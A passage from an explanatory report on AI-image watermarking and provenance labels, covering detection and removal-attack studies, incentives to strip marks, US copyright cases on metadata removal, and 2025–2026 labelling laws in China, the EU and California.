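Google adds its watermark after the image is generated. Watermarks built into the generation process scored higher in Abud and colleagues' benchmark because they survived redrawing better. But a built-in watermark is tied to one model, so a company with many models would need many detectors, some of them slow. Google expects to run detection far more often than marking, as platforms and search engines check more of the web. Using one watermark for everything it generates seems a reasonable choice for labelling at scale, though it gives up some resistance to people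 determined to remove the mark.

In tests on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday edit, a version of the system that Google offers to partners detected 99.98% of marked pictures on average, and 99.72% with every edit at its harshest setting. The rates for the best of the seven rival watermarks were 90.62% and 83.37%. All these figures are for a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 unmarked pictures, so a platform that checked 100 million unmarked uploads would wrongly flag 100,000. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend letting the detector abstain when the evidence is unclear.

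These results show that the watermark survives ordinary edits. They provide little evidence about deliberate removal, because the training averages over ordinary edits while an attacker looks for the most damaging one. Gowal and colleagues describe training against that worst case as largely unsolved, and aimed instead to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale. The cheap attacks that beat SynthID in Cao and colleagues' tests suggest that Google has not achieved this.

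Recovering a credential is also harder than detecting a watermark, because the decoder has to read the whole identifier correctly. The partner version stores 136 bits and reads 99.59% of them correctly after typical edits. If errors were independent, the chance of reading all 136 would be 0.9959¹³⁶, or about 57%. At the harshest settings, with 98.07% of bits correct, it would be about 7%. The true figures are probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in a few badly damaged pictures, and a provider can use some of the bits to correct errors. Still, a platform may often learn that a picture came from AI without being able to find its manifest.

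Google can improve the decoder at any time but can't re-mark pictures already online. An attack on an old encoder therefore keeps working on old pictures unless a new decoder can compensate. Decoder improvements are also a risk for the seller with 300 scrubbed listings, because a later decoder may detect the watermark in pictures that today's decoder misses.

### Catching the removal itself

A removal tool can erase the watermark and still leave traces of its own. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, a study from George Mason University published in May 2026, tested whether software could recognise those traces. The researchers trained an image classifier for each of six attacks to tell the attack's output from clean pictures. Three of the attacks used the full collection of about 158,000 photographs, artworks and generated images. The researchers applied the same ordinary edits, such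 as cropping and JPEG compression, to samples from both groups so that the classifier couldn't just learn to spot edited pictures.

| Attack | How it works | Watermarks removed | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker (the University of Waterloo attack) | Adjusts pixels to disrupt the watermark | 186 of 186 | 99.92% |
| WatermarkAttacker | Adds noise and redraws the picture | 2 of 186 | 99.82% |
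| CtrlRegen+ | Redraws it with closer guidance from the original | 334 of 500 | 99.95% |
| Next Frame Prediction Attack | Alters the image model's internal version of the picture | 168 of 168 | 99.59% |
| Boundary Leakage | Does the same, using information from the detector | 31%, by its designers' count | 99.53% |
| Watermarks in the Sand | Repaints small patches 50 times | 123 of 123 | 99.09% |

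The flagging rates are based on a target of one false alarm per 100 clean pictures. WatermarkAttacker removed hardly any watermarks, yet the classifier caught nearly all its output, so the classifier detects the processing whether or not the removal worked. The researchers also ran five of the attacks on 150 images each. UnMarker removed every watermark and kept every picture close to the original, but the classifier flagged all 150. Only one of the 750 attempts succeeded, and it used Watermarks in the Sand.

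Attackers can try to hide the traces of removal. The researchers altered CtrlRegen+ outputs to fool the classifier, and 99.97% got past it, but a newly trained classifier separated them perfectly from clean images. They also proved that, under idealised assumptions, a removal tool could leave no trace, although nobody knows how to build one for real image models. Simply cropping and resizing an image can already erase some watermarks, but people often do both for ordinary reasons, so a trace of these edits is not evidence of intent to remove a watermark.

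Compression also weakens the evidence. After JPEG compression at quality 85, a common setting, the classifier detected 93.3% of UnMarker's output at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, but only 27.8% at 1 in 1,000.

A platform would need the stricter threshold. Suppose one in 1,000 uploads has had its watermark scrubbed. Among a million uploads, a classifier with 99% detection and 1% false alarms would flag 990 scrubbed pictures and 9,990 others, so only 9% of its flags would be right. In the lamp example, the chance of getting caught had to rise from 2% to about 14.5% to make removal unprofitable. The classifier would far exceed that, but a platform that imposed the $1,000 penalty on every flag would punish about ten innocent people for each guilty one.

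Flags across a whole account are better evidence than a flag on a single picture. A shop that scrubs 300 listings would collect about 297 flags, while an honest shop of the same size would collect about three. This would justify human review but not automatic punishment, because an honest shop that runs every photo through the same unusual filter might also collect hundreds of flags. The researchers want the scores treated as a screening signal and name false accusation as a central risk.

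Each classifier is also trained to recognise only one attack. In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly a defender could catch up with a new attack. With 100 processed images per method, their classifiers caught between 83% and 88% of the output at a false alarm rate of 1%. They also caught output from watermarks that had not appeared in training, though somewhat less often. The study shows that software can learn to recognise a particular kind of processing from few examples. But 12 of the 23 methods were ordinary signal or geometric transformations, so it remains unclear whether software can tell an attack from everyday editing.

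### Labels that cost less and credentials that pay

A platform can also give people less reason to hide AI use, for instance by offering a separate "AI-enhanced" label, which reduced engagement about half as much as "AI-generated" did in the Copenhagen experiments.

Young and colleagues go further and suggest that a checker display a thumbnail of the original photograph and mark the region that changed, so viewers could judge whether the edit mattered. This would also help against people who make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph to discredit it. Software would not have to distinguish a touch-up from a material change, which is difficult because removing a person from a crowd may alter no more pixels than smoothing a patch of sky. But platforms would have to preserve the details of the edit, and most still discard them.

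Halving the loss would not deter everyone. If the label in the lamp example cost $150 instead of $300, removal would still bring in 0.5 × $150 = $75 for an expected cost of $25. The lamp wouldn't qualify for the milder label, since AI made all of it, but the designer would have a reason to claim that it did. Nemecek and colleagues made a similar false claim in manifests that recorded a picture as "edited" when an honest manifest would have recorded it as "created". A watermark could expose the lie only if it showed how much of the picture AI had made, and Gowal and colleagues list partly AI-made content among their unsolved problems.

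A credential can also benefit its holder. Young and colleagues list cameras and phones that can sign their pictures, including the Leica M11-P, Nikon Z6 III and Google Pixel 10. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a picture agency pays $200 more for a photograph with proof of camera origin, and that the label for a small AI retouch costs the photographer $150. Keeping the record earns the photographer a net $50, so L is negative and the photographer has no reason to strip the record. A photojournalist also gets lasting attribution, since a recovered manifest can expose someone who reposts the picture under a false name.

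The more valuable a camera credential is, the more attractive it is to forge. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone strips the marks from an AI image, signs it with a certificate stolen from a device, and adds a statement that a camera took it. They conclude that conventional offline cameras can't support high-confidence results and that manufacturers need to build secure hardware into them. Newer versions of the C2PA standard let certificates show how secure the signing device was, but this helps only if platforms show that information to viewers.

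This reward also goes mostly to people who want to prove that a photograph is real. The lamp designer gains little from proof that software made the lamp. C2PA's illustrator gains a bit more, because the recovered record shows that she never presented the flooded monument as news.

### Counting AI content without naming anyone

In August 2026, Susser and colleagues proposed counting AI content without labelling or punishing particular posts. This would lower q by taking away creators' reason to fear the mark. They apply the same reasoning to companies that buy AI services. Employees may resist a watermark that lets managers monitor them individually, but have less reason to mind one that only shows how much the whole company uses AI.

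Aggregate counting also tolerates a weak detector. If F is the share of posts that the detector flags, f its false alarm rate, and d the share of AI posts it catches, then

AI share = (F − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector catches 28% of AI posts, wrongly flags 1% of other posts, and flags 6.4% of all posts. AI posts then make up (0.064 − 0.01) / (0.28 − 0.01) = 20% of the total. The detector would be too unreliable to judge one student's essay, but it can estimate the share of AI posts on a platform. With a random sample of 10,000 posts, the estimate would be within about two percentage points of the true share.

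The calculation needs a reliable value for d, which falls if people start removing marks. If half the AI creators in this example removed the marks from their posts, the detector would flag 3.6% of posts and the estimate would drop to about 10%, half the true share, so the platform needs creators to believe its promise.

Some people have good reason to distrust a promise not to check individual posts, because the promise is a policy and the same detector can check those posts whenever the policy changes. Santiago Rivera Martínez, the agency head who objected to Claude's watermark, worried about this kind of rule change. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could build an account identifier into the watermark, especially in images and video, and that surveillance might become the commercial reason for adopting watermarks.

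They also describe a case that shows how easily the two uses mix. arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication, stopped accepting certain computer science papers because of an overall flood of AI-written submissions. This also shut out people who had used no AI. More recently, arXiv began banning individual authors whose papers cite sources that don't exist, which it treats as evidence of careless AI use. Neither measure relied on watermarks, but a creator who saw both would reasonably doubt that a count of AI content would be used only for counting.

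Even slight distrust of a platform can make removal worthwhile. A platform that sanctions nobody doesn't penalize removal either, so the $25 cost of removal in the lamp example falls to $5. A designer who could lose $300 from a label gains by removing it if they see more than a 1.7% chance that the platform will break its promise. Someone who could lose only $8 would need to see a chance above 62%. So Susser and colleagues are probably right about most casual users, who have little at stake, but wrong about sellers, freelancers and students with a lot to lose.

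A platform could make the promise more believable by checking only a random sample, deleting the individual scores, and letting an outside auditor confirm this. It could not make the promise for a client, a university or anyone else with access to the detector. Laws that require labels on individual items also limit this approach. Susser and colleagues call their scenarios speculative, and nobody has tested whether such a promise changes what creators do.

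### When a missing mark looks suspicious

In principle, making people distrust files without metadata could protect it from deletion. The designer would then lose buyers' trust by removing the lamp's credential. Susser and colleagues point out that this works only if genuine content also carries credentials, so that a missing one is a reason for distrust.

At present, a missing mark is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 pictures are AI-made and that half of those have kept a signal. Suppose also that two of the 800 genuine pictures have a camera credential, roughly the share of images with any credential in IPTC's Metawatch crawl. Then 100 AI pictures and 798 genuine ones have no mark, so an unmarked picture has an 11% chance of being AI-made, compared with 20% for a picture chosen at random. If 90% of genuine pictures had credentials, only 80 of them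 would be unmarked, and the chance would rise to 56%. A missing mark is grounds for suspicion only when genuine pictures are marked at a higher rate than AI ones.

Young and colleagues expect viewers to grow more sceptical of unmarked content as credentials spread, and worry that authentic pictures will be discredited. Viewers may well become suspicious long before enough authentic content carries credentials to justify it. The people most likely to suffer are those who lack a suitable camera or have a reason to strip their files, such as a witness who films an atrocity on an old phone, or the filmmaker who has removed her name. Governments and companies that want to dismiss such footage could cite the missing credential.

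Questioning images that lack credentials makes more sense where one organisation controls how people take the pictures. An insurer that gives all its inspectors signing cameras can reasonably question an inspector's photo that arrives without a credential, provided its own software doesn't strip credentials.

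## What copyright law's ban on stripping metadata has achieved

Someone who removes a platform's marks can lose their account, and a court can also order them to pay. American copyright law has banned the removal of certain information from creative works since 1998, and photographers have used the ban against software companies and publishers. The ban therefore has a much longer record than any rule about AI marks.

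### Two kinds of knowledge

Congress enacted the ban in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, as section 1202 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. The ban protects "copyright management information", meaning a work's title, the names of its author and owner, the terms for using it, and any number, symbol or link that refers to those details. The IPTC fields in a photograph are an example.

Section 1202 forbids people to remove or alter copyright information, such as a creator's name, on purpose, or to pass on a work when they know that someone has stripped this information without permission. A claimant must also prove that the person knew, or in a civil case had reasonable grounds to know, that the act would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" copyright infringement. For example, a picture editor who deliberately deletes a photographer's name to make room for a headline breaks the law only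 if the editor had reason to think the missing name would help someone use the picture illegally.

A successful claimant can choose statutory damages of between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation instead of proving a loss. The court may triple the award for a repeat offence within three years, or reduce it for someone who had no reason to suspect a violation. The claimant does not need to have registered the copyright, unlike in an ordinary infringement suit (Bersh, 2026, *Beyond Infringement*).

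These sums are large enough to affect the removal condition. The lamp designer stood to gain $150 by removing the signal, at a cost of $5. A 2% chance of paying $2,500 adds $50 to that cost, so removal still pays. A 2% chance of paying $25,000 adds $500, and removal no longer pays. At the higher figure, even a 0.6% chance of losing in court would deter the designer. But plaintiffs seldom used section 1202 until the recent lawsuits against AI developers, according to *Section 1202(b) and AI* (Crusey, 2025).

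### The photographers who lost

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for estate agents. They kept the copyright and licensed the pictures to the agents, who uploaded them to property databases that ran on CoreLogic's software. The software shrank the pictures to save space and speed up loading. It used ready-made code that could not read or write EXIF metadata, so the smaller copies lacked it.

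The photographers sued in 2014 and lost in *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.* (2018), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges found no evidence that CoreLogic knew removing the data would help anyone infringe, so they did not decide whether the company had removed it intentionally.

The photographers argued that metadata is one way to identify a stolen picture, so removing it might let someone get away with theft. The court replied that this is true of any removal, so if a general possibility were enough, every removal would meet the condition about infringement. A claimant must show that the defendant was aware of the removal's probable effect on infringement, for example because of an established pattern of infringement. The infringement need not have happened yet.

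The rule's history supports this reading. Section 1202 implements a 1996 World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) treaty. The treaty's first draft banned knowing removal without requiring a link to infringement. The drafters added that requirement after delegates asked for it.

The facts also weakened the photographers' case. Vandel had learned of two unauthorised uses, both times from the agent who had commissioned the pictures, and had never looked at the metadata of a picture in a listing. Stevens hadn't realised that anyone could read metadata from a picture on the web. The court added that an infringer who wanted to avoid detection could delete the metadata without CoreLogic's help.

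This reasoning excuses most automatic stripping. A company that resizes millions of pictures surely knows that people will steal some of them, but it rarely knows which ones, or whether the metadata would have made a difference. A picture agency that regularly catches infringers by searching for its own metadata would have a better case, especially if it had warned the platform. Few photographers search this way, partly because platforms have been deleting the metadata.

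A Californian court was even more forgiving in an earlier case, in 1999. It found that a search engine had not broken the law by displaying thumbnails without the owner's information, because the full-sized originals still had it, according to *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023). The same reasoning would apply to many of the smaller copies that social networks make.

### A cropped credit

Claims do better when someone removes a name from a particular picture and then uses the picture without permission. A magazine hired Peter Murphy to photograph two radio hosts in New Jersey and printed his name in the margin near the fold. The hosts' station put the photograph online with the credit cropped out. The trial judge ruled for the station, but the Third Circuit revived the claim in *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group LLC* (2011).

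According to Loeb & Loeb's *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group LLC* (2011), a law firm's summary, the appeals court found that a printed credit may count as copyright management information and that fair use did not protect the station's copy. IP in Brief's *What Copyright Management Information Does the DMCA Protect?* (2012) explains that the court also refused to limit the term to information in an automated copyright system. The court did not decide whether the station was liable, although the Ninth Circuit later cited the ruling as imposing liability.

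The two cases differ in who removed the information and what they did next. Murphy accused the station of infringing his copyright and removing his credit from the picture. CoreLogic's software processed pictures that the agents were licensed to use, and nobody could identify an infringer who had benefited from the removal.

Bersh argues that courts have applied the knowledge requirement so loosely that it hardly limits liability, particularly for AI developers. The stage of the lawsuit may partly explain why Stevens and Vandel still lost. A claimant needs only a plausible account at the start, but they lost after both sides had gathered evidence. Even at the early stage, claims against AI companies have had mixed results, according to Sterne Kessler's *Newsrooms vs. Neural Nets*.

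Courts also disagree about how closely the stripped copy must match the original. In 2022 a California federal court dismissed a claim over artworks that someone had altered only in opacity and position. A year later a Texas court held that superficial changes did not defeat a claim. The Ninth Circuit heard arguments on this question in February 2026 in *Doe v. GitHub*, a suit by programmers over the use of their code to train AI.

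The outcome could matter for watermark removal. A tool that deletes metadata leaves the picture unchanged, but a tool that attacks an invisible watermark may redraw the whole picture. If the law covered only identical copies, using the watermark tool would carry less legal risk.

### Facebook in a German court

European countries have a similar ban because they also implemented the WIPO treaties. The treaties protect information that identifies a work, its author or its owner, or that states its terms of use. *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) notes that removing this information can itself violate national law. Germany's ban is section 95c of its Copyright Act.

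The Berlin photographer Rainer Steußloff used the ban to sue Facebook for deleting the IPTC data in uploaded pictures. He won on 9 February 2016, and the judgment became final when Facebook did not challenge it within six months. PetaPixel's *German Photographer Sued Facebook for Removing EXIF Data, and He Won* (2016) reported that Facebook could face fines of up to €250,000 if it kept deleting the data. It also suggested that Facebook might start preserving the data worldwide, because it was unlikely to build a separate system for Germany.

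The photographer's victory over Facebook is weak because the company seems to have ignored the case and lost by default, according to Aldred in *German photographer sues Facebook over image metadata stripping and wins*. No judge had to weigh a defence. Section 95c also contains the treaty's condition about aiding an infringement, so a platform that defended itself could have made CoreLogic's argument. Aldred also wondered whether Facebook could avoid the problem by having users agree in its terms of service to the deletion of metadata.

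Facebook kept more metadata afterwards. It removed every EXIF field in IPTC's 2016 test, but by 2019 it was keeping the EXIF creator and copyright notice. IPTC called this a small improvement and still didn't rate Facebook as compliant.

Photographers would need those fields to assert a claim, which is consistent with the ruling having had some influence. But photographers had also been complaining for years, and the tests can't show how much was due to the ruling and how much to the complaints. Facebook still deleted XMP, so a photographer whose name appeared only there was no better off.

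### Does "made by AI" count?

Section 1202 was written to protect the names of authors and owners, and an AI notice may contain neither. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies on July 21, 2023* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2024) argues that the section nevertheless covers AI watermarks, because courts have accepted that digital watermarks can be copyright management information. It also proposes giving AI companies the copyright in their models' output by default, so that they would have a financial reason to maintain good marks.

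The statute's wording offers some support. If the record that an invisible watermark points to names the copyright owner, the number in the watermark arguably refers to protected information. The statute also lets the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, add types of protected information by regulation, although a notice about how someone made a picture would be a stretch.

The case against applying section 1202 to AI watermarks is stronger. A photographer's watermark shows whose picture it is, while SynthID shows which company's technology produced it. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, argues that section 1202 does not give even human authors a general right to be credited. It would be odd to read it as giving the public a right to know that a picture has no human author.

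Fully AI-generated work may also have no copyright to infringe. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2023), a federal court in Washington upheld the refusal to register copyright in a picture that its owner described as created autonomously by a computer, and an appeals court affirmed the decision in March 2025. If the lamp picture has no copyright, copying it isn't infringement, and removing the mark can't help anyone infringe. Bersh notes that section 1202 doesn't expressly require the work to be copyrightable, but a claimant still has to connect the removal to an infringement. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) considers this link the more serious obstacle for claims against AI companies too.

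Copyright can still protect AI-assisted work. ScoreDetect's *How AI Watermarking Impacts Copyright Laws* quotes Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, as saying that human creativity expressed through AI systems "continues to enjoy protection". A photographer who retouches one corner with AI still owns the photograph. If a stranger deletes its Content Credentials to repost it, the photographer's name disappears along with the AI notice, and the removal of the name may give the photographer a claim.

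But even where a copyright exists, the law bans removal only "without the authority of the copyright owner", and the people with the most reason to remove an AI mark often own the copyright. A photographer who wants to avoid an "AI info" label can authorize the removal. So can the lamp designer, if the editing was creative enough to qualify for copyright.

| What a claimant must show | CoreLogic's software drops a photographer's name | A station crops out Murphy's credit | A designer scrubs the AI mark from the lamp |
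|---|---|---|---|
| The information is protected | Yes, names in metadata can qualify | Yes, a printed credit can qualify | Doubtful |
| The owner did not authorise removal | Not decided | Murphy had not agreed | Unlikely if the designer is the owner |
| The removal was deliberate | Not decided | Someone cropped the picture | Yes |
| The remover knew it would help infringement | No evidence | Not settled on appeal | Perhaps no copyright to infringe |

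The default copyright proposed in *Harvard Law Review* would close the permission gap, because the designer would then need the provider's consent. But providers don't seem eager to own what their users make. The same article notes that OpenAI once promised not to assert copyright over DALL·E images, and that owning images could make companies liable for harmful ones.

In most of the AI lawsuits of 2025 and 2026, authors accuse AI companies of stripping the authors' names from training data, so the cases help little in deciding whether copyright law's ban covers notices of AI origin. Tech.co's *New Law Could Make Removing Watermarks From AI Content Illegal* reports that US senators have proposed a separate ban on removing AI watermarks, which suggests they did not think copyright law was enough.

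### What an intent test reaches

*A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that section 1202 is hard to enforce because it depends on knowledge or intent. But the lawsuits did have some effect. CoreLogic changed its software to preserve EXIF data within months of the 2014 complaint, about two years before it won in the trial court, although the photographers said that it still removed IPTC fields. The company evidently could keep the data once it had enough reason to. Since the court later held that CoreLogic had not broken the rule, the change is better evidence for the value of suing than for the value of the rule.

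The ban has done much less to change the industry's practices. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test were stripping metadata in 2025, 27 years after Congress passed the ban. Under *Stevens*, a company that knows its software deletes metadata is liable only if it also knows, or has reason to know, that the deletion will probably lead to infringement.

Deliberate removal would be easier to prove for AI marks, because someone who pays 10 yuan for a program advertised as removing AI labels can't plausibly say that the label vanished by accident. A ban that required proof only of deliberate removal, with no link to copyright, could therefore be used against the sellers in Guangzhou and their customers, if anyone traced them.

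A ban on deliberately removing the mark would miss a platform that loses it while resizing a picture, since the platform can say that it only wanted a smaller file. A duty to preserve the mark would be easier to enforce against platforms, because a regulator could upload a marked file, download it again and check whether the mark was still there, without having to prove what anyone at the company knew.

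## Labelling laws of 2025 and 2026 and whom they bind

Since 2025, governments have written rules specifically for marks on AI-generated content, and these rules apply without proof of copyright infringement. China forbids people to remove the marks and requires companies to add and keep them. The European Union and California impose duties on companies, but neither punishes a person merely for deleting a mark.

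| Rule | AI providers | Platforms | Makers of removal tools | Ordinary users | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: labelling measures, from September 2025 | Must add hidden labels, and often visible ones | Must look for labels, show a notice and add their own record to the file | Must not supply tools for malicious removal | Must declare AI content and must not maliciously remove labels | Left to other laws |
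| EU: Article 50 of the AI Act, from August 2026 | Must mark output so that software can detect it | Encouraged to keep the marks | No ban | Must disclose deepfakes and some texts if they use AI professionally; no ban on removal | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California: AI Transparency Act, from August 2026 | Must hide a mark in images, video and audio | From 2027, must show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | No ban | No duty | $5,000 per violation per day |
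| India: amended IT rules, from February 2026 | Must label output and embed an identifier | Must ask uploaders about AI use and check the answers | No specific ban | Must declare AI content on large platforms | Platforms can lose their legal protection for users' posts |
| United States: COPIED Act, a Senate bill | Would have to let users attach provenance data | Could not strip it | No specific ban | Could not remove it in order to deceive | Government and private lawsuits |

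### China's chain of duties

The Chinese central government's measures bind both the providers that generate AI content and the platforms that distribute it. The provider must write a hidden label into the file's metadata, with its name or code and a reference number. A platform that receives the file must check for that label, and Article 6 prescribes three notices depending on what it finds. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is. If the metadata contains no label but the uploader declares AI use, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label in the metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it calls the content "suspected" AI.

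In all three cases the platform must also add its own name or code and a new reference number to the file's metadata. A picture that someone saves from one app and posts on another should therefore carry a record, which most platforms outside China fail to provide. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate AI content and check how those apps label it.

These duties make removal more tempting. Every platform in the Guangzhou jewellery test labelled the untouched pictures, so q in the removal condition starts close to 1. The "suspected" notice is supposed to keep q low by flagging files that have lost their label, but no platform flagged the scrubbed pictures. That leaves Article 10, which forbids malicious removal and supplying tools or services for it, as the deterrent.

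Article 10 sets no fine, and Article 13 leaves penalties to other applicable laws and regulations, so S depends on the case. 马 (2026), in *细化“显著标识”标准 完善全链条前端防护*, describes a Beijing company whose AI-generated presenter claimed on a livestream that ordinary food strengthened the immune system. The market regulator fined the company 5,000 yuan, about $700, for false advertising. Suppose the lamp designer faced a fine of that size for removing a label that was otherwise certain to appear and would cost $300. Removal costs $5, so it would be profitable unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 42% ($295 ÷ $700). A closed account could cost a busy shop much more than the fine, so the threshold would be lower for an established seller than for someone with a new account.

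### What the Chinese campaigns caught

Chinese regulators have published more enforcement figures than anyone else. TechNode (2026) reported on a campaign against unlabelled AI content in February. On 30 April the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a broader four-month campaign, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The regulator published the results of the campaign's two phases in official notices, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

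| Announced in 2026 | Main targets | Accounts penalised | Items removed | AI products, sites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Unlabelled AI content | 13,421 | Over 543,000 | Not given |
| July, phase one | Unregistered models, weak filters, poisoned training data, missing labels | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million | Over 14,000 |
| September, phase two | False information, violence, impersonation, harm to minors, fake engagement | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million | Over 2,400 |

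Only the February figures deal specifically with labels, and even those include fabricated stories and impersonation, which the regulator would have punished anyway. The figures are also small. If a million accounts were publishing unlabelled AI content, a guess that may well be too low, the campaign reached about 1.3% of them.

The later campaign's priorities did include tutorials on deleting AI labels and the sale of removal tools, 尹 reports, and by late June regulators had punished some of the people behind them. But the official notices do not include a count of those people. More than 1,300 AI products were taken off online shops in phase one for breaking the rules, and some may have been removal tools. In September the regulator published seven types of case as a warning to others. These included AI-altered versions of classic novels and software that runs fake accounts, but none involved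 removing a label or selling a tool for it.

Companies are easier targets because a company with an app to protect can't disappear. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that in April regulators punished three platforms for failing to label AI content properly. They used inquiries, orders to fix the problem and warnings, which are mild penalties, and also punished the staff responsible. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration concluded investigation into CapCut, Jianying, Maoxiang, and Jimeng AI* (2026) appears to describe the same case, though it names four products, perhaps because Jianying is the Chinese version of the video editor CapCut. Huawei's app store has since started checking labelling when it reviews generative AI apps.

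Small sellers can evade enforcement. Wang Jun, a Beijing lawyer whom 马 quotes on fake news reports that sell health products, says sellers send the videos to elderly people through recommendation feeds and private groups, where inspectors rarely see them, and close the account as soon as someone complains. Wang adds that regulators base the fine on the advertising fee, which they often can't establish, so the fine is low. The same obstacles apply when someone removes the AI label first, so the people most likely to remove labels for money face little chance of being caught and a small penalty if they are.

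The Chinese ban has pushed large companies to label AI-generated content, and it gives regulators grounds to take down sellers of label-removal tools when they happen to find them. But dozens of these tools were still on sale two months into the campaign, which suggests that the ban hasn't made removing labels risky for customers.

### The European duty to mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate labelling duties for providers of AI systems and for deployers, the people and organisations that use those systems professionally. Providers must mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose that content is AI-generated when they publish a deepfake, or text that informs the public on a matter of public interest and that no human editor has reviewed.

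The article is short, and the Code of Practice fills in the detail. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced it on 10 June as a voluntary guide, and about 190 companies had signed by August. Once the Commission and the member states' AI Board judge the Code adequate, signatories may rely on it to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026).

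Providers that sign the Code commit to more than the Act strictly requires. The Commission's guidelines treat watermarking as one of several techniques and let a provider use only one technique if it works well enough. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Code requires both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Jones Day describes the requirement as at least two layers of marking "where necessary", because no single technique currently meets the Act's standards.

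The second layer raises C only if platforms look for it. The Code encourages platforms to keep the metadata but does not require them to. Forensic detection of AI content that has lost its marks is also optional under the Code, because the methods aren't mature.

According to Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signatories also commit to making their marks as hard to remove as they can, and their terms of use must prohibit tampering. The Code doesn't make them responsible for customers who ignore those terms. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) asks whether the provider whose mark failed or the platform that carried the video would be liable if someone stripped the mark from a deepfake and spread the video widely. The Code doesn't settle this, and the firm expects the question to matter more as regulators step up enforcement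 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

Systems already on the market on 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The evidence of compliance at the deadline comes from announcements by large providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and any investigation into a provider that missed the date would have barely begun. For breaches of Article 50, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small firm.

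### What a person who strips a mark risks in the EU

Suppose the lamp designer works in Lyon and removes both layers from the picture. The Act does not ban this. The provider could close the designer's account for breaking its terms, but the designer could open another.

The designer's main legal risk comes from the separate duty to disclose. Slaughter and May summarise a deepfake as an image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. If the shop sells a real brass lamp and the AI picture passes for a photograph of it, the picture arguably qualifies. Because the designer used the generator professionally, they would have to give the public a visible notice whether or not the hidden mark was still there. The American law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that, in the Commission's view, a provider's invisible mark doesn't fulfil that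 duty. The shop only bought the picture, so it may not be a deployer.

Removing the mark is still profitable under these rules. The designer gains $150 and spends $5, so the expected penalty would have to reach $145 to cancel that profit. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that a national authority investigated one picture of a lamp, the fine would have to be $145,000, which no authority is likely to impose on a freelancer. A person who removes a mark for private amusement falls outside the Act's definition of a deployer.

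Edwards, the internet law scholar, expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat evidence that someone used a removal tool as "quite a smoking gun". A seller already in trouble for a misleading advert would find it harder to call the AI picture an honest mistake after using such a tool. This raises S only for people who also do something else wrong, which is probably where a penalty does the most good.

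The European rule works better against avoidance because it binds every provider, which removes most of the disadvantage a provider would face if it marked its content and its competitors did not. Gaps remain where models are open or providers mark content only in some regions. Fábrega and colleagues observe that without outside pressure, providers may put other financial priorities ahead of marking.

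### California turns to the platforms

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and amended it in October 2025. The amendment moved the start date for providers to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's, and added duties for platforms from 1 January 2027 and for makers of cameras and phones from 2028.

The provider rules cover systems that are accessible in California and have more than a million monthly users or visitors. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the rules apply to images, video and audio but not text. They therefore don't explain Claude's text watermark. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

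The platform rules come closest to a duty that a regulator could test by uploading one file. They apply to large social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines, with a threshold of two million monthly users. Such a platform will have to look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, tell users when that data shows that content came from AI or a camera, and let them inspect it. It must not knowingly strip the data if keeping it is technically feasible.

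A platform could dispute both qualifications. It could maintain that its software loses credentials unintentionally, the argument that helped CoreLogic, but IPTC's published tests make that hard to maintain. TikTok's signed downloads weaken any claim that keeping the data isn't feasible. The size of the penalty may matter more. One violation a day for a year comes to $1.825 million, which the largest platforms would hardly notice, but the total would be enormous if courts counted every stripped picture as a separate violation.

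The law should raise q, because a platform that must read credentials and show what they contain will miss fewer of them. It doesn't raise S for the person who uploads the file, because it places no duty on users. With the invented lamp figures and no sanction at all, the designer would make $265 from removal instead of $145 if q rose from 0.5 to 0.9. Accidental loss should fall, but deliberate removal should become more attractive, at least for people whose files carry no signal except metadata.

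From 2027, California will also bar sites that host generative models for download from knowingly offering ones that leave out the required disclosures. The rule covers distributors of open models, whom the European provider duty hardly covers, but someone in California could still download a model from a site elsewhere.

### India and the federal bill

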